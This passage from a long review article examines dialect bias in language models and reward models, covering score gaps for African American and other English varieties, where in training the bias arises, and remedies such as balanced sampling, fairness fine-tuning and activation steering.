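| Skywork, Llama 8B | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | +0.48 | +0.42 |
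| Skywork, Gemma 27B | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| QRM, Llama 8B | +0.01 | +0.14 |
| QRM, Gemma 27B | −0.07 | −0.10 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B, from the base model | +0.41 | +0.35 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B, from the chat model | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Ai2, Llama 70B | +0.03 | +0.06 |

Eight of the ten gaps are significant, with five favoring SAE and three favoring AAE. The two 8B models from Ai2 have gaps in opposite directions, although they differ mainly in whether developers started from the raw version of Llama or the version trained to follow instructions.

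The sign of the gap also depends on the task. Averaged over the ten models, the gap was +0.43 points for programming, −0.08 for logic and −0.14 for planning, while the gap for mathematics (+0.04) could be due to chance. Yang's description of the effects as uniformly small, with no d above 0.25, holds for the four tasks only when the models are pooled. Pooling lets opposite gaps cancel, and d reaches 0.42 for individual models.

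Yang fairly calls this bias "incoherent", but the Bradley-Terry formula makes it less surprising. The formula only compares replies to the same prompt, so adding ten points to the score of every reply to one prompt would not change the training loss. Training purely on such comparisons therefore does not put scores for different prompts on a common scale, and the SAE and AAE versions of a problem are different prompts. The gaps in the table may be partly arbitrary offsets that happen to vary with dialect.

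In a second test, Yang asked, "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the models score single words and word fragments as answers. Some of these occurred only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", and others only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The dialect words scored 0.55 points higher on average than the SAE words (a d of 0.27).

Yang concludes that reward models penalize dialect in context and not because of individual words. The claim about context is too strong, because some of the gaps in context favor dialect. The word test is also a poor measure of how the models treat dialect. "Lil" and "Calculate" aren't two versions of the same word, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to the test question in any variety of English. The SAE list may score lower because it contains more words typical of homework problems.

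### Which gaps survive training?

The two studies seem to disagree, since one found a consistent preference for SAE and the other found a mixture. Some of the difference must come from the texts and the models, but the studies also measured different things, which training treats differently.

When developers train a language model on rewards, they normally also penalize it for drifting too far from the model they started with, called the reference model. For a single prompt, training looks for the reply probabilities P(y) that maximize

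sum of P(y) × r(y) − β × sum of P(y) × log [P(y) / P_ref(y)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities are from the reference model's, and β sets how much that distance costs. At the best solution, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. That requires the following quantity to be the same for every reply:

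r(y) − β × log [P(y) / P_ref(y)]

Solving for P(y) gives

P(y) = P_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the equation for reply A by the one for reply B removes Z:

P(A) / P(B) = [P_ref(A) / P_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

The odds depend only on the difference between the two rewards. If a reward model takes half a point off every reply to an AAE prompt, r(A) and r(B) both fall by half a point and the odds don't change. The gaps Yang measured would cancel out in the same way if they were the same for every reply, but Yang scored only the correct answers, so it isn't clear that they were. If AAE lowered the reward for a correct answer by 0.3 points and for a wrong answer by 0.1, the correct answer's lead would shrink by 0.2 points.

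A gap between two replies to the same prompt doesn't cancel. If SAE replies score g points higher than equivalent AAE ones, training multiplies the odds of an SAE reply by exp(g / β). With g = 0.2 and β = 0.1, that is exp(2), or about 7.4. Suppose the reference model would answer a certain prompt in AAE 30% of the time and in SAE otherwise. A gap of 0.2 would have these effects:

| β | Odds of an SAE reply multiply by | AAE replies after training |
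|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 0.8% |

So a small gap can almost eliminate AAE replies if the penalty for drifting is weak.

In this formula, g has to be in the reward model's own points, so Cohen's d can't be used in its place. In Yang's table, QRM's Llama model has a larger d than Skywork's 8B Llama model (0.14 against 0.09, ignoring the signs), but its gap in points is about 20 times smaller. Mire and colleagues published only d for the replies, so their results show which way these reward models would push a trained model but not how strongly. Developers can also choose β to suit the scale of the rewards, so readers can infer little from even a gap in points unless they know β.

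Shared shifts still matter under a fixed cutoff, for example when a developer trains the next model only on answers that score above it. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 and half of the answers to SAE problems pass, a shift like the 0.48 points of Skywork's 8B Qwen model would reduce the pass rate for AAE problems to about 41%. The next model would be trained on fewer AAE problems, even though the answers were no worse. With models whose gaps favor AAE, more answers to AAE problems would pass the same cutoff.

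The odds formula also describes a perfect optimum for every prompt, but real training covers only some prompts. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* gives an example of how much this matters. Ryan, Held and Diyi Yang (2024; a different Yang wrote *The Dialect Tax*) used a reward model called Starling to score answers that named different countries in response to questions such as which country has the best flag. Starling's ranking of 21 countries had a correlation of 0.93 with Americans' ranking in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model trained with Starling's scores barely shared these preferences, and ranked countries much like other models built on the same base model.

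Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries rarely came up in training, so the rewards for them had no effect. AAE prompts are probably rare in training too, which would limit the direct effect of a dialect gap. However, a model could learn from SAE prompts to answer in SAE, then answer all other prompts the same way. Measuring how often a model answers in AAE before and after reward training would be more convincing than any calculation from the reward model alone.

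### Indian and Nigerian English after alignment

Developers usually turn a raw language model into an assistant in two steps, together called alignment. They train it first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on preferences, with or without a reward model. Ryan and colleagues checked how each step affected the way models handle three national varieties of English.

Researchers used transcripts of a guessing game in which one player describes a secret word without using forbidden words. The players were American, Indian or Nigerian. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and had models guess the word. Before alignment, the models got about 5% to 8% right, with a difference of about one percentage point between varieties of English. After alignment, the difference was as large as 17.1 points.

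Most of the increase came from the first step. These are the gains in accuracy for two assistants built on the model Mistral 7B, before any preference training:

| Assistant | Indian | Nigerian | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | +15.2 | +20.3 | +29.3 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | +20.3 | +27.9 | +36.3 |

Preference training changed much less. It significantly raised the American score of one assistant, Zephyr, and had no significant effect on another, Starling. So reward models can't account for much of this gap.

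Alignment may not be the only cause of the 17-point gap. A raw language model often continues text instead of following instructions, so it would fail at this game in any variety of English. Scores near 5% leave no room for a gap that large. The models might already have understood American players better, and fine-tuning might have made the difference visible. The transcripts also aren't matched pairs, so Indian and Nigerian players may have given different kinds of hints, or referred to things that rarely appear in mostly American training data.

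Newer evidence on reward models and these varieties is thin. Yang's word test included Indian and Singapore English text produced by a rule-based converter. Words found only in the Singapore texts scored higher than the SAE words (d = 0.40), while the Indian words scored about the same as the SAE words (d = 0.03). The test has the same weaknesses for these varieties as for AAE. There appears to be no direct test of how reward models score whole replies in Indian or Nigerian English.

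### Which dialect should a model answer in?

A reward model that prefers SAE replies to AAE prompts isn't necessarily wrong, because many AAE speakers seem to prefer them too.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 conversations with characters such as doctors and teachers and had three language models rewrite the characters' lines in light, medium or heavy African American English (AAE). Twelve university students who grew up with AAE and used it often rated the Standard American English version higher on every quality, including warmth and similarity to themselves. Its lead was especially large for trustworthiness and for suiting the role. Ratings fell as the AAE got heavier.

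This result may reflect how badly the African American English (AAE) was written. The heavy versions contained more than three respellings per turn, and raters remarked that most of the models sounded like a young man, though the prompt had asked for a middle-aged woman. The setup was also odd because only the chatbot's lines were in AAE, so the students weren't judging a reply to someone who wrote as they did.

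The ratings changed when eight students heard the conversations. They preferred a chatbot with an African American voice to one with a standard American voice. They rated the version that combined the African American voice with SAE wording highest, and they also rated light AAE above the standard voice on warmth and similarity. So the raters didn't object to a chatbot that sounded Black, although eight people from one university can't represent AAE users in general.

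A much larger experiment with text had a similar result. Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Not Like Us, Hunty*, showed 498 AAE speakers two short videos and asked them difficult questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. An assistant suggested answers in AAE for one video and in SAE for the other. Participants accepted the SAE assistant's suggestions more often, trusted it more and found it less frustrating. But people may most want a formal tone when questions have right and wrong answers, so the result might not hold for casual conversation.

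In the survey in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, 104 Black Americans chose between SAE, AAE, automatic matching, a switch they controlled, and no preference for different situations. Most answers were SAE or the switch. SAE was the favorite for finishing emails, and automatic matching was more popular for text messages than elsewhere. In a separate part of the study, Black Americans rated AAE written by language models about as authentic as transcripts of real speech and didn't find it mocking. The models had examples of real AAE to copy, which may explain why their output did better than Finch's.

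These studies support making SAE the default for formal and factual tasks and letting users change it. They don't support favoring SAE by nearly the same amount regardless of user or task, as the reward models in the converted-text experiment do. The loss of accuracy is a problem even for users who want answers in SAE, because the reward model still needs to recognize the better answer when the question is in AAE.

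Replying to a user also differs from continuing the user's own text. A doctor can answer a patient in SAE without implying anything about how the patient talks, but a phone that finishes an AAE message in SAE switches the sender's own words into another dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. The survey answers about email suggest that people's views vary even on this.

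The clearest test would be a prompt that explicitly asks for a reply in AAE. Whatever the right default is, an SAE reply to that prompt fails to follow the instruction, and a good reward model should score it lower. Neither Yang nor Mire and colleagues tested such prompts. Testing them with replies written by AAE speakers would show whether a reward model favors SAE only as a sensible default or penalizes AAE even when the user asks for it.

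## Where in training does the error arise?

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, so its treatment of dialect may predate its training on preferences. Developers first collect text, fit a tokenizer that cuts the text into pieces, and train the model to predict the next piece. They then train it further on labels or preferences. SAE has a measurable advantage at most of these steps, but it is much harder to show that any one advantage causes a wrong score.

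### How much AAE is in the training text?

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, ran the TwitterAAE classifier over 12 open collections of training text. AAE was the most likely label for 0.18% of the documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had relatively little filtering. The share was 0.07% in C4, 0.007% in the original RedPajama and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text. Because the collections are very large, these small shares can still represent many documents, such as about 280,000 in C4.

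Many of those documents aren't AAE. Three native speakers read a sample from C4 and found AAE features in 45% of the documents to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those to which it gave 0.9 or above. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier probably also misses some AAE, such as a quotation in a news story, because it labels whole documents.

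The AAE that does get into training data can be a poor sample of how people talk. In the filtered version of C4, AAE speakers judged 51% of the texts with AAE features unlikely to be by a native speaker. One of these texts came from a company account that told readers to "Ball out by clicking the link below". About 12% of the documents classed as AAE overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics.

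Filters remove some of the AAE from the training data. C4's filter dropped pages that contained any word from a list of insults, slurs and vulgar terms. It cut the collection by about 8%, from 395 million documents to 365 million, but removed 37% of the documents classed as AAE.

Newer filters use models to score each document. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them on text from RedPajama-v2, and 13 gave AAE lower average scores than SAE. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the word list. The team chose texts with a classifier probability of at least 0.8, but native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the C4 documents in that range. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, much of the "AAE" in the test was lists of search terms, which a good filter should remove. Most of the filters also scored transcripts of AAE conversations higher than AAE tweets and lyrics, so the type of text may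 affect the scores as much as the dialect does.

### What happens when developers change the text?

Models trained from scratch provide better evidence that filtering matters. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4 and others on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective API had scored as toxic. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents.

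The team measured loss, which is higher when a model assigns a lower probability to a text. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on AAE tweets than on white-aligned ones (5.53 against 4.77). Filtering out "toxic" text widened the gap, so such filtering can make a model worse at predicting AAE.

Swearing might explain part of the effect, because the AAE tweets were more likely than the others to count as toxic. The strictest filter raised the loss by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic. The experiment also didn't test how the models judged anyone's writing.

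Adding dialect text has had less consistent effects. In the tests by Painter and colleagues, extra training on regional English helped only one of three models detect sarcasm. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), a study of Québec French, reports that the benefit of extra training depended strongly on how well the model already handled the variety. Training only on informal text made eight of nine models worse at understanding regional expressions. These results suggest that a shortage of text is not the whole problem, though Painter and colleagues added fairly little text, and extra training can also damage what a model has already learned.

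### British English: rarer, but not stigmatized

Like the German dialects and Sa'idi Arabic, AAE is both rare in training text and stigmatized, so it is hard to tell which of the two matters. British English is a useful comparison because it has plenty of prestige but is less common online than American English. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, followed 1,813 matched pairs of British and American forms through the stages of building a model:

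| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Six collections of training text | 73% to 87% American spellings, 61% to 75% American vocabulary |
| 21 datasets for later training | 76% American forms overall, 81% in preference, reward and safety data |
| Nine tokenizers | British vocabulary took 13% to 19% more tokens, and British spellings took 3% to 5% more in eight of the nine |
| Predictions by ten models | All ten had a higher loss on the British form, even when both sentences had the same number of tokens |
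| Answers by ten models | 66% to 79% of answers were closer to American English when the prompt asked for "English" |

When the prompt asked for British English, the share of answers in American English fell to between 30% and 70%, depending on the model and the type of question. The program that classified the answers mislabelled only about 10% of a set of BBC passages as American, so its errors can't explain all of the remaining American answers.

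Tokenizers can also carry the American advantage from one developer to another. StableLM-2 comes from a British company, but its tokenizer split every test word exactly as GPT-4's did.

Rarity therefore seems to be enough to make a variety harder to predict, even without stigma. Nayeem and Rafiei didn't ask models to grade the writing or give opinions of the writers, so their results don't show whether models mark British English down. They also found that the loss gap grew over the later stages of training in all five model families they compared, but they acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could show why.

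### Does the tokenizer cause the gap?

Most tokenizers build their vocabulary from sequences of characters that often occur together, so common words become single tokens and rare ones get broken up. "Building" may be one token, while "buildin'" becomes "build", "in" and an apostrophe. Yang found that tweets in African American English took about 0.07 more tokens per word than their Standard American English versions, or about seven extra tokens per 100 words.

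That difference is small, and extra tokens don't correlate well with errors. Indian and Singapore English text from the Multi-VALUE converter usually took fewer tokens than the SAE originals, but Pan and colleagues found that models mostly answered fewer questions correctly in both dialects than in SAE.

Yang tested the tokenizer's role more directly by feeding text to nine models one character at a time. With this input, "building" and "buildin'" are both strings of characters, so neither has the advantage of being a single token. If splitting words into several tokens were causing the mistakes on the ReDial problems, the accuracy gap between SAE and AAE should have shrunk. It narrowed in four models and widened in five, and the overall change wasn't statistically significant.

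This is decent evidence that the way a tokenizer splits the prompt isn't the main cause. Tokenization could still contribute, because the models were trained on normal tokens throughout. If split words had kept a model from learning that "buildin'" means "building", spelling the word out at test time wouldn't fix that. Nine models are also too few to detect a small change.

Yang also trained a simple classifier to identify the dialect of a problem from a model's internal state just before it answered. The classifier was right at least 99% of the time with normal input and at least 86% with single characters. This is expected because the dialect was in the prompt. The internal state could encode the dialect without the dialect changing the model's answer.

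To see how the choice of tokenizer affects a model, researchers have to train a model with each one. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025) did this with small models of 110 million parameters in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*. They varied the text used to build the vocabulary, the size of the vocabulary, and the rules for first splitting text into word-like units. The splitting rules mattered most. The best tokenizer for tasks where dialect shouldn't affect the answer, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, was not the best for tasks that depend on form, such as deciding whether two texts have the same author. Tokenizers therefore affect how small models handle variation, and a grader that should ignore dialect may need a different tokenizer from a tool that should detect it.

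### Is AAE harder to learn from?

Yang measured the loss of nine models on the ReDial problems before they had any training as assistants:

loss = average of −log P(next token)

The loss was higher for AAE in all nine, by an average of 0.56 nats (natural-log units). Since exp(−0.56) is about 0.57, a typical AAE token got a little over half the probability of a typical SAE token.

Some of that gap could come from memorization. The SAE problems come from public benchmarks such as GSM8K and HumanEval, and the AAE versions are newer, so the models are more likely to have seen the SAE wording during training. Testing models on newly written SAE problems would show how much this matters. A higher loss also doesn't necessarily mean worse understanding, since models made fewer mistakes on SAE with missing characters than on AAE, even though theSAE with missing characters was harder to predict.

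Yang calculated a gradient for each problem in each variety. A gradient lists how a small change in each of a model's parameters would affect the loss on a text, and training uses it to adjust them. Yang compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers and measured the cosine similarity between pairs. The average similarity was 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems, but only 0.35 for the SAE and AAE versions of the same problem. Yang concludes that the same content in dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated content in SAE.

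This conclusion doesn't follow, because the gradient of a next-word prediction depends on the words by design. Suppose a model has read "They don't have" and gives "any" and "no" a probability of 0.5 each, so it has no preference between the SAE form and the AAE one. Before it calculates probabilities, the model gives each word a raw score. The gradient for a raw score is

P(word) − 1 if that word comes next, and P(word) if it doesn't

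If the text continues with "any", the gradient is −0.5 for "any" and +0.5 for "no". If it continues with "no", the two values swap, so the cosine similarity between the two gradients is −1. Although the model is neutral between the dialects here, the two sentences push it in opposite directions.

Yang's own controls point the same way:

| What Yang compared with the SAE problem | Average gradient similarity |
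|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem with 5% of characters replaced at random | 0.50 |
| The same problem with random characters inserted (5%) | 0.47 |
| The same problem with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem with every other letter capitalized | 0.29 |

Capitalizing every other letter lowered the similarity more than AAE did, even though it doesn't change the meaning, so the measure seems to track how much the surface of a text has changed. The unrelated SAE problems may also have inflated similarity scores, because problems of the same type can share set phrases, such as the numbered steps in the planning problems.

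Gradient similarity didn't predict mistakes either. It averaged 0.348 when the model solved both versions of a problem and 0.354 when the model got at least one wrong. Yang reasonably takes this as a sign that the effect isn't limited to hard problems, but it also counts against the idea that gradient differences explain the accuracy gap.

The result does support a narrower claim. After a small training step on text A, the loss on text B changes by roughly

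−(step size) × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

If the gradients are about equally long, a low similarity means that training on an SAE problem helps the model less with predicting the AAE version of that problem than with predicting another SAE problem. A model would therefore need real AAE text to predict AAE well, so the shortage of such text in the training collections matters more.

### Who writes the labels?

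A model can understand AAE and still learn a bias from its training labels. In the 2019 experiment by Sap, Card and colleagues, workers rated AAE tweets as less offensive when the instructions named the dialect. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examines whether annotators' own beliefs also affect their ratings.

In the first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, five of them in African American English (AAE). People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist, but the correlation was only 0.089, so these beliefs account for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings. No belief or identity significantly predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts, and Black and white raters didn't differ significantly.

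In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservative raters found the AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist, but these posts could also contain swearing. Conservatives in the first study rated swearing as more offensive even without AAE, so dialect may not be the reason. The abstract calls the associations "strong", which is reasonable for the posts with anti-Black content (correlations of up to 0.57 in size) but not for the AAE posts.

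Together, the two papers suggest that labels for AAE depend more on what annotators know about the dialect than on their race or politics. The comparison is rough because the papers used different posts and asked different questions.

Biased labels can also affect models that generate text. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) used comments labelled for toxicity to make GPT-2 less toxic. This made harmless AAE tweets much harder for the model to predict, more so than their SAE versions. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high for AAE as for SAE before the change, and almost 400 times as high with one method at its strongest setting.

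Xu and colleagues blame biased labels, which is plausible, but they didn't repeat the experiment with corrected labels. Their training comments also came from a different source than the tweets. Further training on any set of mostly SAE comments might have made AAE tweets harder for the model to predict, whatever the labels.

Much less is public about preference data. Mire and colleagues noted that developers disclose little about their annotators, and Nayeem and Rafiei's audit covers the text but not the people who annotated it. The 81% share of American forms describes whole datasets, so it can't show whether annotators preferred those forms or just saw more of them.

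### Correlation and cause

These advantages would tend to occur together even if only one of them caused wrong scores. A rare word usually splits into more tokens and has a higher loss, and it probably appears less often in preference data. Yang concludes that the penalty for dialect builds up at every step, but the study trained no models, and its reward-model scores didn't consistently favor SAE. Yang acknowledges that the study can't identify where the disparity enters.

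A convincing experiment would be to train two models that differ in only one respect, such as whether a filter had removed AAE from their training text, and have both grade the same matched pairs. Nobody seems to have done this with a large model. Welbl and colleagues came closest, but they measured loss instead of grades. Kim and colleagues retrained a small filter to reduce its dialect gap, but even closing the gap wouldn't show what caused it.

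### Lower scores, or errors in both directions?

An easier way to tell some of the causes apart is to compare the errors they would produce. If annotators label harmless AAE as offensive, a filter trained on their labels should flag AAE too often, whether or not it is harmful, as the 2019 classifiers did. If a model's training text links AAE with insults and stereotypes, the model should rate people who use it less favorably, as the models in Hofmann and colleagues' tests did. Neither explanation fits OpenAI's moderation service, which caught slightly fewer harmful prompts in AAE than in SAE.

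Misreading could explain both kinds of error. Sabadin and colleagues blame both on judging text by its surface. They argue that a shortage of data can't be the whole problem because AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most data. That argument is weak because AAE makes up less than 0.2% of the documents in every collection that Deas and colleagues examined.

For a grader, misreading would probably pull scores toward the middle, because a grader that can't tell how good an answer is may fall back on a typical mark. A simple model of this is

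score = average + k × (deserved score − average)

where k is 1 for a grader that reads perfectly and 0 for one that learns nothing from the text. Suppose the average is 5 out of 10, and k is 0.9 for SAE and 0.7 for AAE. An answer that deserves 9 gets 8.6 in SAE and 7.8 in AAE, so dialect costs the writer 0.8 points. An answer that deserves 2 gets 2.3 in SAE and 2.9 in AAE, so dialect adds 0.6.

If a model misreads dialect, it should score good answers too low and bad answers too high. These errors could cancel out, leaving an average gap close to zero even though strong writers lost marks. The null result for GPT-4o in mathematics can't rule this out. A general penalty for dialect, whether from labels or from stereotypes, should instead lower scores at every level of quality. Researchers could distinguish the two by plotting the dialect gap against the quality of the answer.

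## What reduces the error, and what does it cost?

Developers can try to reduce dialect error by changing a model's training data, training targets, internal activations or prompt, or by changing the text it reads. Which change helps probably depends on the cause of the error. For example, if a model misreads AAE, an instruction to be fair adds no information about what the text means. Most studies of remedies measure how similar a model's judgments of two matched texts become, and fewer check whether those judgments are still right.

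### Adding a little dialect data

After finding that some image-prompt filters over-flagged dialect, Kim and colleagues trained new filters on the same small language model that NSFW-T uses. They kept the training set at roughly 4,150 prompts and varied how many were in dialect. They sorted the prompts into 12 groups, one for each combination of variety (SAE and five dialects) and label (harmful or harmless). Worst-group accuracy is a filter's lowest accuracy among these groups.

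Filters trained only on Standard American English (SAE) averaged 95% accuracy overall but 68% in the worst group. Their false positive rates in dialect differed from the SAE rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When 1% of the training prompts were in dialect (about 40 prompts, or eight per dialect), worst-group accuracy was 99.5% and the average difference in false positive rates was 0.12 points.

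When dialect made up 0.5% of the training prompts, ordinary training still left a gap of 5.2 points. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples, and 20 dialect prompts barely affect an average over 4,150. The team tried two ways of giving the dialect prompts more influence.

Group-balanced sampling draws each small batch of the filter's training data so that every group makes up about a twelfth of it. The ten dialect groups then fill 83% of a typical batch, although they make up 0.5% of the data. Each dialect prompt is drawn about 1,000 times as often as each SAE prompt.

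GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) uses the same sampling but also changes the goal. It minimizes the average loss of the worst group instead of the average over everything. Suppose harmless AAE prompts have an average loss of 0.9 and the other 11 groups have 0.1. With balanced batches, the ordinary average is

(0.9 + 11 × 0.1) / 12 = 0.17

which looks fine. GroupDRO works on the 0.9.

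| Training method, with 0.5% dialect data | Worst-group accuracy | Average gap in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | 5.24 points |
| Group-balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.00 points |
| GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.93 points |

Sampling accounts for 2.24 of the 2.31 points by which GroupDRO narrowed the gap, so the worst-group goal added almost nothing. But the results varied so much between training runs (standard deviations of 5.6 to 6.8 points, with ten runs per method) that even the gain from sampling could be due to chance. The benefit of going from no dialect data to 1% is much clearer.

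The near-perfect scores probably wouldn't carry over to real users. GPT-5.4 wrote the dialect prompts for both training and testing, so the filters were tested only on the same imitation of dialect they had been trained on. The task may also have been too easy, because the harmful prompts came from a collection of risky prompts and the harmless ones from photo captions. In the published examples, the harmless prompts are mostly strings of phrases such as "35mm lens, f/2.0, shallow depth of field", while the harmful ones read like sentences from a story. A filter could get nearly everything right by recognizing the format. Eight examples might teach it to recognize photo captions in Jamaican English without teaching it much about the dialect.

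This remedy did not visibly worsen results for SAE in the experiment. It requires every training example to be labeled with its variety of English, and most datasets don't have these labels. The SAE-only filters caught harmful prompts equally well in every variety, so the experiment can't show whether more dialect data would help a filter like OpenAI's, which misses more harmful prompts in dialect. Extra training on regional English has had much less consistent effects on larger language models.

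### Training for equal scores

Another option, counterfactual fairness fine-tuning, trains the model to give both versions in a matched pair the same score. Kondapally and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-3.1-8B, one of the models that had rated AAE tweets lower on traits such as articulation. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For each pair, they set the target for both tweets to the score the model had originally given the SAE version.

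When the model rated tweets one at a time, Cohen's d fell for about half of the 12 traits, including laziness, unsophistication and incoherence. It rose for others, including intelligence, articulation, aggression and rudeness. The paper's introduction contradicts these detailed results by listing intelligence and articulation among the improvements. When the model rated tweets side by side, the changes were mostly smaller, and the gap narrowed for four traits but widened for eight, so the training carried over poorly to comparisons.

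A larger d doesn't have to mean a larger gap in points. Training on equal scores could shrink both the average gap and the variation between gaps. Imagine a trait with an average gap of 0.3 points and a standard deviation of 0.6 before training, and 0.1 and 0.125 afterwards:

before: d = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

after: d = 0.1 / 0.125 = 0.8

The gap is a third of its old size, but d, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation, has gone up. Some of the apparent failures could also be cases where the gap shrank while d rose, and the average gaps in points would show whether they are.

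If a model gives the SAE tweet 4 for articulation and the AAE tweet 2, training both toward 4, 3 or 2 would close the gap equally well. Kondapally and colleagues chose the SAE scores as the target because they were less negative, and they acknowledge that this makes one dialect the reference point. SAE scores also vary from tweet to tweet, so training toward them preserves some distinctions, whereas a model trained only for equality could give every tweet a 3.

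The Standard American English (SAE) score may itself be wrong. It may be too high because the rewriters tidied the text, or the model may have misjudged the tweet in both dialects. For essays or mathematics answers, developers could use marks from people who know both varieties as the reference, but there is no obvious equivalent for judging how intelligent a tweet is.

### Changing the model's internal activations

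Each layer of a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation. Researchers have tried to reduce dialect error by changing these numbers directly.

An early example is *TADA* (2023), which added small trained modules, called adapters, to a language model. Training brought the model's representation of sentences with inserted dialect grammar closer to that of their SAE originals. Developers could then combine the adapter with another trained for a task in SAE. This consistently improved results on dialect versions of GLUE. Pan and colleagues mention a related 2023 proposal to use LoRA to map hundreds of grammatical structures to their SAE equivalents.

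*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses a newer method, activation steering, that needs no training. The team used it against the two problems from its audit of six open models: a preference for SAE endings after AAE beginnings, and sentiment labels that changed with dialect. Steering works in three steps:

1. The team ran 7,000 matched pairs through the model and subtracted each SAE hidden state from its AAE counterpart. The average difference gives each layer a "dialect direction", which points from SAE toward AAE.
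2. To find the layers that matter, they added noise to the AAE markers in 1,200 sentences, then restored the original hidden state in one layer at a time. They kept the four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for the AAE ending.
3. When the model is in use, a program adds the direction to the hidden state of every token in those four layers:

new hidden state = old hidden state + β × layer weight × dialect direction

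The weight is larger for layers that mattered more in step 2, and β sets the overall strength. The team chose β for each model on 1,000 pairs and tested it on 2,000 others:

| Model | Same sentiment label in AAE and SAE, before → after | AAE ending chosen after an AAE beginning, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% → 86% | 39% → 58% |
| Phi-3 | 73% → 77% | 33% → 57% |
| Mistral | 79% → 86% | 30% → 50% |
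| DeepSeek-R1 | 55% → 63% | 44% → 66% |
| Gemma-3 | 80% → 85% | 43% → 61% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 51% → 65% | 41% → 65% |

Steering raised the share of AAE endings by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for LoRA fine-tuning. Three AAE speakers from the research team also compared the steered and original models' continuations of 200 AAE posts, without knowing which model wrote which. In 73% of their judgments, the steered model's continuation matched the writer's dialect better, and in 10% the original model's did. They flagged 5% of the steered model's continuations as exaggerated AAE, compared with 35% of the original model's.

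The sentiment results matter more for judges, and they are harder to interpret. The program adds the same vector v to AAE and SAE text, which leaves the difference between them unchanged at the first layer it alters:

(AAE state + v) − (SAE state + v) = AAE state − SAE state

Later layers may treat the shifted states more alike, so steering could still work as intended. But agreement would also rise if the model called more posts "neutral". The paper reports how often the two labels agree but not how often they are right, so this explanation remains possible.

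Steering makes the models somewhat worse at predicting SAE text. Perplexity on SAE text rose by 19.4% in Phi-3 and by less than 5% in the other five models. Too much steering is clearly harmful: at the highest setting, Phi-4's perplexity on SAE rose from 26.5 to 45.2, and it chose the SAE ending after an SAE beginning 68% of the time, down from 89%. At the chosen settings, scores on general knowledge and mathematics questions changed by at most 2.5 points, but these tests had only 500 and 200 questions, too few to rule out a loss of two or three points.

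Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so developers who rent a closed model can't use it. People don't always want a model to write more AAE, either. Annotators for *DialectLLM* (2026) thought that models should leave out as many as 90% of a dialect's catalogued features when replying, depending on the dialect. Steering is therefore better suited to a tool that completes a user's own sentences than to a chatbot.

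### Telling the judge to be fair

Prompting is the easiest remedy to apply, but the results conflict. Kondapally and colleagues told models to rate both dialects fairly, which reduced the bias in side-by-side ratings and, for several traits, in single ratings. The reduction was sometimes larger than with fine-tuning, but it depended on the wording and varied between runs. In the steering study, an instruction to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent raised agreement between sentiment labels by at most 4 points. Four worked examples helped Mistral more, raising its agreement to 84%, close to the 86% it reached with steering, but they did little for Phi-3 and Gemma-3.

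The findings conflict partly because of what the studies measure. In the mathematics study, the prompt that described AAE raised all the scores but hardly changed the gap, so a test on the AAE answers alone would have made the prompt look like a remedy. Every prompt in the essay study included an instruction to ignore style, so the study can't show whether that instruction reduces the error.

The instruction also has to suit the task. The steering study prompted models to judge only meaning and ignore dialect. That instruction doesn't favor an AAE ending after an AAE beginning, so the small rise in the share of AAE endings, 2 to 6 points, is unsurprising. "Continue in the writer's dialect" would have been a fairer prompt to compare with steering.

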